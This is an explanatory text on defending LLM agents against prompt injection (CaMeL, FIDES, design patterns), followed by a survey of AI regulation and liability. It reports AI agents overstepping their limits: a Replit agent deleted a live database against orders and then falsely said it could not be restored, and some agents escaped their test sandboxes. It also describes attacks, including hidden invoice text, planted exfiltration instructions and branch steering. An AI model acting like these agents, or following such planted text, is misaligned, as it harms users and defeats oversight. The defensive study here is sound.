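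Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) cites Willison's rule as an inspiration but covers more. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs", such as e-mails from strangers.
- B: "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data", such as a payment system or a user's inbox.
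- C: "An agent can change state or communicate externally", for instance by deleting a file or sending a message.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval.

The two rules give different answers for the invoice assistant, though people often treat them as equivalent. If the assistant cannot send messages or open web pages, it has no obvious way to communicate with a thief, so it passes Willison's test. But it has all three of Meta's properties, because it reads strangers' e-mails, uses supplier records and adds payments to a queue. The difference matters because a fraudster doesn't need to steal any data to redirect a payment.

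The company could comply with Meta's rule by removing A, accepting invoices only from senders it has verified. It could instead remove C by having a clerk confirm each payment. Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session, for example by searching the web, then losing its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

A session here means a context with nothing left over from earlier work. Memory poisoning can corrupt an agent's saved notes, so a cautious operator would count them as untrustworthy inputs. Meta warns that the rule does not cover an agent's mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

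### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They recommend narrower agents, built so that untrusted text the agent has read cannot trigger harmful actions. They describe six design patterns for such agents, all of which leave an attacker some influence.

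| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Trigger a listed action, if he writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change the contents that go into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about his own document |
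| Dual LLM | A planning model with tools handles untrusted text only by reference, and a model without tools reads it | Falsify the values behind the references |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Falsify values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request from the model's input once it has served its purpose | Influence the steps before the deletion |

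One of their examples is an agent that searches a folder for this month's invoices and e-mails them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model call reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. At most, an attacker can get a malicious file included in the e-mail, which they could also do by writing an ordinary invoice.

### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL is a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the pair of models that Willison had proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), and adds information-flow control, which means labelling data by trust or secrecy and enforcing rules on where the labelled data may go. It works as follows:

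1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but no untrusted text. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results in variables, whose contents the planning model never receives.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and must answer in a set format, such as an e-mail address.
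4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Values calculated from others inherit their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the operator's policy for that tool. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

If a clerk asks the invoice assistant to process the morning's invoices, the plan might look like this in simplified form:

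```
for mail in read_inbox(today):
    invoice = quarantined_model("order number, amount, account", mail)
    order = find_order(invoice.order_number)
    supplier = find_supplier(order.supplier)
    if invoice.amount == order.amount and invoice.account == supplier.account:
        queue_payment(supplier.account, order.amount)
    else:
        refer_to_clerk(mail)
```

Suppose one of the e-mails contains the fraudster's invoice with its hidden line about a new bank account. The planning model never receives that line, and its plan contains no command to update a record, so the interpreter will not run one. The quarantined model receives the line and may well follow it, but it can do no more than return false values. If it returns the fraudster's account number, the comparison fails and the invoice goes to a clerk. If it returns the supplier's real number, the money goes to the supplier,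 because the plan pays the account in the company's records.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample rule that blocks a payment if untrusted data has affected the recipient or the amount. In the plan above, an order number from an e-mail determines which order and account the program looks up. Strict tracking would therefore label both the recipient and the amount as affected, and the rule would block every payment. The company would need a narrower rule, such as allowing a payment if the account is in the supplier register and the amount matches an unpaid order.

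### A correct plan with false data

CaMeL's design guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted data cannot add an action to the plan. Such data can still determine which planned branches the program takes and supply the values it uses.

Suppose the clerk writes: "Acme has changed banks. Update its record with the account number in its latest e-mail." The planning model correctly writes a program that finds the e-mail, extracts the number and updates the record. If a fraudster sent the e-mail, the program will save the fraudster's account number, and that number will pass every later comparison with the record.

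Debenedetti and colleagues added labels to the two-model design to deal with this kind of attack. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains their example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Anyone who can edit the notes can substitute another address. With labels, a policy can require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. If it doesn't, the interpreter asks the user.

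A label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. If the clerk approves Acme's new account number without phoning Acme, the fraud succeeds. If the company trusts e-mails whose sending domain passes a technical check, e-mails from a fraudster who has broken into Acme's mailbox will also be labelled as trusted.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed by Microsoft researchers. FIDES plans one action at a time, whereas CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program in advance. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, but its planning model can inspect a variable's contents. If it does, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, as in Biba's more flexible policy, and the agent can no longer take certain actions.

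In the simplest version, every piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The label of combined data is the join of the separate labels, written ⊔, with T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U. For an action with important consequences, let ℓ₀ be the label of the decision to act and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels of its arguments. The strictest policy allows the action only if

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T.

A less strict policy might require the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient to depend only on trusted data, but let the message's text depend on a web search.

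Secrecy labels list the people who may read a piece of data. If Anna, Ben and Clara may read a contract, and Ben, Clara and David may read a price list, then only Ben and Clara may read a summary of both. The software blocks any attempt to e-mail that summary to anyone else.

FIDES can also take into account how much information an attacker could convey. A yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model carries one bit, while an 18-digit account number carries about 60. An untrusted yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so an operator might let it decide whether the agent creates a calendar entry, even though the attacker may still choose the answer.

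The secrecy guarantee covers the data that the agent sends but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices, a gap that Costa and colleagues acknowledge and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also discusses. Suppose the agent sends a supplier one of two standard replies, depending on whether the company's secret price limit is above a certain figure. Neither reply contains the limit, but the choice between them reveals one bit of information about it. Twenty such choices could distinguish about a million possible limits.

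### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the simulated tasks in AgentDojo and compared it with a basic agent that puts all tool results straight into the model's input. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows how many injections succeeded, excluding cases the researchers judged the benchmark had miscounted, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

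| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Policies stopped every injection for both agents, so FIDES's advantage is that it completes more tasks. Averaged over the four areas, the basic agent's completion rate fell from 84% to 42% when the researchers enforced policies, while FIDES with policies completed 50%. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's completion rate was on average 16 percentage points higher than the basic agent's.

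The zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of future attacks, so it could wrongly mark a field as trusted, and an attacker could then use that field.

Many of the failures on banking tasks resulted from the policy's design. These tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. Reading the file made the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocked the payment. In 43.8% of the banking tasks, the right actions depended on data that the agent had to look up first, compared with 5% of the office tasks. A better model can reduce planning mistakes but not failures caused by the policy.

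The policies also don't ensure that the agent makes sensible decisions. One task was to change the user's password if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions from the model, which changed the password because one amount was large. No policy prevented this, since the model had used only trusted data.

Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL can complete vary widely. In a revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a new run of CaMeL's released code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but when there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%), while SecureClaw completed 59. This run may understate CaMeL's performance, because it needed an adapter to connect the code to the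 benchmark and SecureClaw's developers had little reason to tune a competing system. A company should test such a system on its own tasks before relying on either figure.

### Approvals saved

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair to agents with information-flow control. Companies rarely let an undefended agent act freely. GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, runs read-only tools by itself but asks the user before it uses others. An agent with information-flow control needs to ask only when it cannot establish that an action complies with the policy.

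They therefore measure the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals per task. The agent gets no approvals when k = 0, and the measure equals the ordinary completion rate when k is unlimited. Earlier studies compared protected agents at k = 0 with undefended agents at unlimited k. On AgentDojo, even simple information-flow control reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the ordinary completion rate.

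The paper's own system, Prudentia, also tells the planning model which policies apply, so that the model can avoid needless violations. Without any approvals, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If a harmless e-mail lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the e-mail once rather than approve ten actions.

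Asking users fewer questions should reduce approval fatigue, but each answer then has larger consequences. For example, a clerk who endorses a fraudster's invoice after reading it on screen also endorses the white text hidden in it. To reveal that text, the software would have to show exactly what the model will receive.

### Writing the policies

Someone has to decide which sources to trust, which actions have important consequences and who may read what. Debenedetti and colleagues list this work of specifying and maintaining policies among CaMeL's main limitations. Willison says he has trouble thinking through security policies himself and is nervous about asking ordinary users to do it. If the policies are too strict, the agent keeps asking for approval and users may begin to approve everything, but the labels don't protect anything if the policies are too loose.

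CaMeL applies its policies as the program runs, so it may refuse a plan at the last step, after a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to find such problems earlier. It converts the plan into a diagram of all the steps it could take, and a program called a model checker searches the diagram for policy violations before any tool runs. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of the violation and tries to repair the plan. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

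This method can also enforce rules about a whole task. For example, a rule could require a security team's agent to eventually close any incident ticket it opens. CaMeL's policies cannot naturally express such a rule because they apply to one action at a time.

CaMeLoT can use a language model to translate rules from plain English into formal logic. Software rejects translations that are malformed or refer to tools that don't exist, but it can't check whether a well-formed rule means what the company intended. Mathematicians who use Lean have the same problem when they formalize the statements of their theorems.

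### Several agents and whole screens

Labels have to stay attached to data when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without extra policies. One searched a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to e-mail the applicants' data to an outside address.

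The attack succeeded even though each agent's protection worked as designed. The coordinating agent never exposed its planning model to the planted text, but it included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model received the instruction and added the e-mail to its plan.

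Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents send trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On an extended version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the new version. The 0.2% figure could easily make the system with CaMeL in each agent seem safer than it is, because an attacker who knows about the weakness can target it. The new version completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

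Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. A tool for sending e-mail has a clear purpose, but a click at certain coordinates might close a window or delete a file. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model writes a program that allows for what may appear on the screen, such as a cookie notice or a login page. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

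It also remained open to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An advertisement can imitate a cookie notice, so that the agent clicks on it while following its planned steps for closing such notices. Policies help little here, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the image with the page's underlying code, and asking another model, but they found ways around both checks.

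These results come from benchmarks, and there is little public evidence of how CaMeL or FIDES would perform in a company's daily work. Commercial products mostly use simpler limits. Willison has collected dozens of reports of injections that could steal data from well-known products, and says suppliers usually fixed them by blocking the route through which data could leave.

### The Replit database

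The same limits are useful when no one is attacking. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, which offers online programming tools. He reported telling the agent to make no more changes without permission. It then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,100 companies. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

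Neither rule of thumb would have prevented this. The agent had access to a sensitive system and could change it, but it was following its user's project rather than a stranger's text, so it had only two of Meta's three properties. FIDES in its basic form would also have allowed the deletion, because the command came from a trusted conversation. Costa and colleagues note that a model can misread a user's intentions and do comparable harm even when all its data are trusted.

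Least privilege would have prevented this, because an agent that is writing and testing software can work on a copy of the database, with a login that does not open the live one. Lemkin's order to stop making changes was only more text for the model to interpret, whereas a database rejects commands from a login without permission, however the model interprets its instructions. Replit's chief executive responded by announcing automatic separation of development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. Backups that the agent cannot delete would limit the damage from mistakes that other controls don't prevent.

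### Agents that leave their test environments

In 2026, more than one AI developer disclosed that agents had left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. This is more serious than a deleted database, because testers rely on isolation when they do not yet know what an agent will do.

CaMeL and FIDES offer limited protection against an agent that breaks out while pursuing its assigned task, because both trust the planning model. They prevent untrusted text from misdirecting the plan, but such an agent may be following a plan of its own. For the same reason, their guarantees don't cover a model with a backdoor from poisoned training data. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and a dishonest supplier could exploit that assumption.

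An operator who tests a capable agent should therefore treat it as a possible attacker inside the sandbox, one that can try many routes quickly. Every permitted connection is a possible way out, even one that only downloads software packages. It is safer to block all connections by default and enforce the block on a separate machine that the agent cannot administer. The sandbox should also contain no passwords or keys that work elsewhere, to limit what the agent gains if it gets out. Meta's example of an agent without property B is a web researcher in a restrictive sandbox with no saved logins. If a hole in that sandbox leads to the company's network, the agent has all three properties and may be unsupervised.

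## Standards, law and liability

Developers and operators decide how much to spend on the protections described so far, but other people often bear the losses when those protections are missing. Public bodies try to correct this with voluntary guidance, binding duties to take precautions, and liability, which makes someone pay after harm occurs.

The rules also have to divide responsibility among several parties. One company may have trained the language model inside the invoice assistant, a second may have built the assistant, and the manufacturer runs it with its own clerks. In EU law, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market is the "provider", and an organisation that uses the system in its work is the "deployer". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls them the developer and the user. A clerk who releases payments is neither a provider nor a deployer, because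 he acts for the deployer.

### Voluntary guidance

The best-known American guidance is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which any organisation may adopt in whole or in part. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: senior managers take responsibility for decisions about risk, and the organisation lists its AI systems and plans for failures in other companies' data and models.
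- Map: staff write down what the system is for, who will use it, what it does not know and how much risk the organisation will accept.
- Measure: staff test the system under conditions similar to those of its use, before deployment and regularly afterwards, and document any risk they cannot measure.
- Manage: the organisation ranks the risks, responds to them and recovers from failures, in the summary given by arc42's *NIST AI RMF*.

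A hospital that followed these steps would discover its model's high error rate on portable scans and decide what to do about it. But NIST sets no limit on error rates, so the hospital could follow every step and still accept that rate.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published more specific advice. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) lists ten practices, including taking data from authoritative sources where possible, logging every change in a signed record that nobody can rewrite, checking hashes and restricting access. The agencies want organisations to protect new data and user feedback as carefully as the original training data. To follow this advice, the manufacturing company would have to check its saved invoices before each quarterly training. CISA's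 *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) directs the advice at defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but only encourages them to review it.

Most of these practices protect data from tampering, so they would not catch an account number that the assistant misread before the company signed the record. The agencies also suggest that buyers require a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from *known* compromised data. Such a certificate gives the buyer someone to hold to account, but it does not cover poisoned data that nobody has discovered.

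NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme on the identity, security and compatibility of agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The centre also asked for comments on how to secure agents. At launch the programme gave companies nothing to comply with, but the law firm Pillsbury expects it could eventually influence purchasing requirements and the supervision of regulated industries.

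Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight. Morrison Foerster's *NIST Releases Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) notes that NIST's publications often become standard industry practice, and that regulators and prospective buyers may judge a company by them. In 2016, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission wrote that the lapses it had alleged in its enforcement cases corresponded to the core functions of NIST's cybersecurity framework.

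### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes binding duties, most of which apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components of some regulated products. The invoice assistant is not on the list, so the articles below do not apply to it, even if it could misdirect large sums of money. The hospital's X-ray model would be high-risk if a company sold it in the EU, because diagnostic software of this kind needs an independent assessment as a medical device.

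Article 10 requires providers to examine how they collected and labelled their data, look for gaps and biases, and use datasets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system, so a test set with too few portable scans might well fall short.

Article 14 requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Providers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, though awareness may not be enough, since even experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions.

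Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after its sale, they must reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort its later inputs. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. The article covers inputs designed to make a model err and attempts by outsiders to alter a system's outputs, though it does not name prompt injection.

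Article 26 gives deployers duties of their own. The table shows how the Act divides the work for a high-risk system.

| Problem | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty training data | Examine and correct the data | None, unless it becomes a provider |
| Unsuitable inputs | Describe the inputs the system needs | Use relevant, representative inputs where it controls them |
| Wrong outputs | State the accuracy and make oversight possible | Assign trained people with the authority to intervene |
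| Attacks | Build in protection | Follow the instructions and report serious incidents |

A hospital that substantially modifies a model it has bought becomes the model's provider, unless the original assessment already allowed for the change. The first provider must then give the hospital the information it needs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU AI Act, extended the fines for other breaches of the high-risk rules to providers that fail to do so. These fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

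### Later dates and unfinished standards

That amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, also postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The National Law Review gives hiring and credit assessment as examples of stand-alone uses.

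Some systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. Under the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. An X-ray model first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale to private clinics for years without complying with Articles 10, 14 and 15. Its provider might also hesitate to update it, even as scanners and patients change.

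EU legislators blamed the delay largely on missing technical standards. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write "harmonised" standards, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the subjects, including dataset quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

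CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of these standards, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard takes effect as a harmonised standard. The standard covers a provider's procedures, so a provider could follow all of it and still not know what level of accuracy is appropriate. The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. Its drafters want to give objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately addresses a vulnerability.

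Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 publications from the responsible committee and 35 still in development. To speed up the work, the standards bodies cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

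Even a finished standard is unlikely to set one accuracy figure for all systems, because far more errors are acceptable in a film recommender than in the invoice assistant. A general standard can specify how providers should choose, measure and report accuracy, but someone still has to set the required level for each use.

### How medical device regulators handle changes

Medical device regulators have long set such limits case by case. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices for a stated use before they go on sale. A manufacturer normally needs another review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement is a poor fit for models that developers retrain every few months.

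In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which under the FDA's guidance has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For the hospital's model, the plan might allow retraining on new portable scans, as long as the new version misses no more than 5% of diseased lungs on a separate test set and does no worse on scans from fixed machines. The manufacturer could release the new version without asking the FDA again, but only if it met both conditions.

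This method defines accuracy for one device and makes the manufacturer commit to the test before seeing the result. It works less well for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can list all its uses in advance. Since February 2026, American manufacturers have also had to meet a revised quality management rule, which incorporates the international standard ISO 13485 and covers areas such as design checks and complaint investigations.

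In the EU, AI-based medical devices will remain subject to both the device rules and the AI Act, although the Omnibus moved machinery out of a similar double regime. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where the device rules already give equal protection, so that it can limit duplicate duties.

### Who has paid for false outputs

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

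Air Canada had pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another. It also rejected what it took to be a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The ruling does not bind other courts, but because it applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, a company that lets a chatbot answer for it should expect similar treatment elsewhere. In the same month, a German court in Kiel held a business information service responsible for wrongly publishing that a company faced deletion for lack of assets. The service's software had attached an official notice to the wrong company, and the lack of human involvement did not excuse the service.

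Developers have a better defence when someone else uses their model. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued over ChatGPT's false claim that he had embezzled money. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI. The journalist who received the claim had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he did not believe it. The host also failed to show that OpenAI had been negligent or that he had suffered any loss. Air Canada's customer, by contrast, had good reason to rely on the airline's own website.

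However, suppliers can sometimes be sued directly over their customers' use of a system. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that software for screening applicants had discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed him to sue the supplier as an agent of the employers that used the software, without deciding whether the software had discriminated. Professional users are responsible too, and lawyers have been fined for submitting precedents that ChatGPT invented.

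### The new Product Liability Directive

Liability for harm caused by a machine learning system often depends on whether someone took reasonable care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. For some kinds of harm, it lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

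The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove a defect. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. If an attacker exploits a weakness in the product, the manufacturer can still be liable, and the attacker's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes.

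The manufacturer has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. A backdoor that no practical test can detect might qualify. The manufacturer would probably have to explain why the backdoor could not have been found by other means, such as inspecting the model or the supplier's records.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, and companies cannot claim under it. A patient harmed by a missed diagnosis could therefore use it, but Moffatt could not have, nor could the manufacturing company after a payment to a fraudster. Claims like the last two depend on contracts and national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

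The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the claimant may be able to seek compensation from the state. For medical AI, a patient cannot obtain the presumption of a defect by showing a breach of Article 10 or 15 of the AI Act until August 2028, nearly 20 months after the new liability rules begin, though a breach of the existing device rules may be enough.

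### Whether to make robustness mandatory

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to manipulation, but there is no accepted test of resistance to adaptive attacks. These attacks have defeated most of the published defences that researchers tried them on. If regulators set a maximum attack success rate, developers could pass by training their models on the official attacks. Buyers would then put too much trust in the certificate, and honest providers would have to pay for an uninformative test.

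This is a good argument against a pass mark, but many duties do not need one. An inspector can establish whether a provider recorded the origin of its data and kept logs. In *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020) argue that risk management can limit the damage even from an attack that nobody foresaw. They suggest similar questions, such as whether anyone checked the integrity of the datasets and whether only authorised staff had access to them. They combine the answers into scores for confidentiality, integrity and availability, weighted by the importance of the task. A high score shows that an organisation has put its controls in place, but not how often an attack would get past them. An organisation could also treat the questions as paperwork.

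Limits enforced outside the model are easier to verify because they do not depend on what an attacker writes. An inspector can log in as the assistant and try to change a supplier's account number or queue more than the daily maximum.

The law can also require a provider to keep responding to attackers. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus will prohibit the sale of AI systems that foreseeably produce intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. The legislators expect these safeguards to match the state of the art and account for foreseeable circumvention, but did not specify a success rate. They also expect the provider to correct observed misuse. A similar duty for prompt injection would require a provider to address reported attacks, although regulators and courts would have to decide much of what "reasonable" means.

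Incident-reporting duties can supply evidence that tests do not. Help Net Security lists deadlines of four hours for major incidents under DORA, the EU's financial-sector rules, and 24 hours for an early warning under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. California allows 15 days for incidents involving the most advanced AI models, and New York will allow 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027. These laws cover different organisations, and none would necessarily apply to a single misdirected payment.

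Liability needs no advance test either, because a court examines a failure that has already happened, but the court still needs a standard to judge it by. Walters lost partly because he could not show what OpenAI should have done differently. Under the new directive, a manufacturer could argue that people are not entitled to expect an assistant to resist every injection when no existing product does. That argument is much weaker if the manufacturer gave the assistant access it did not need. Binding duties on access, records and incident reports would give claimants specific failings like this to point to, so the case for imposing them is much stronger than the case for requiring a robustness score.
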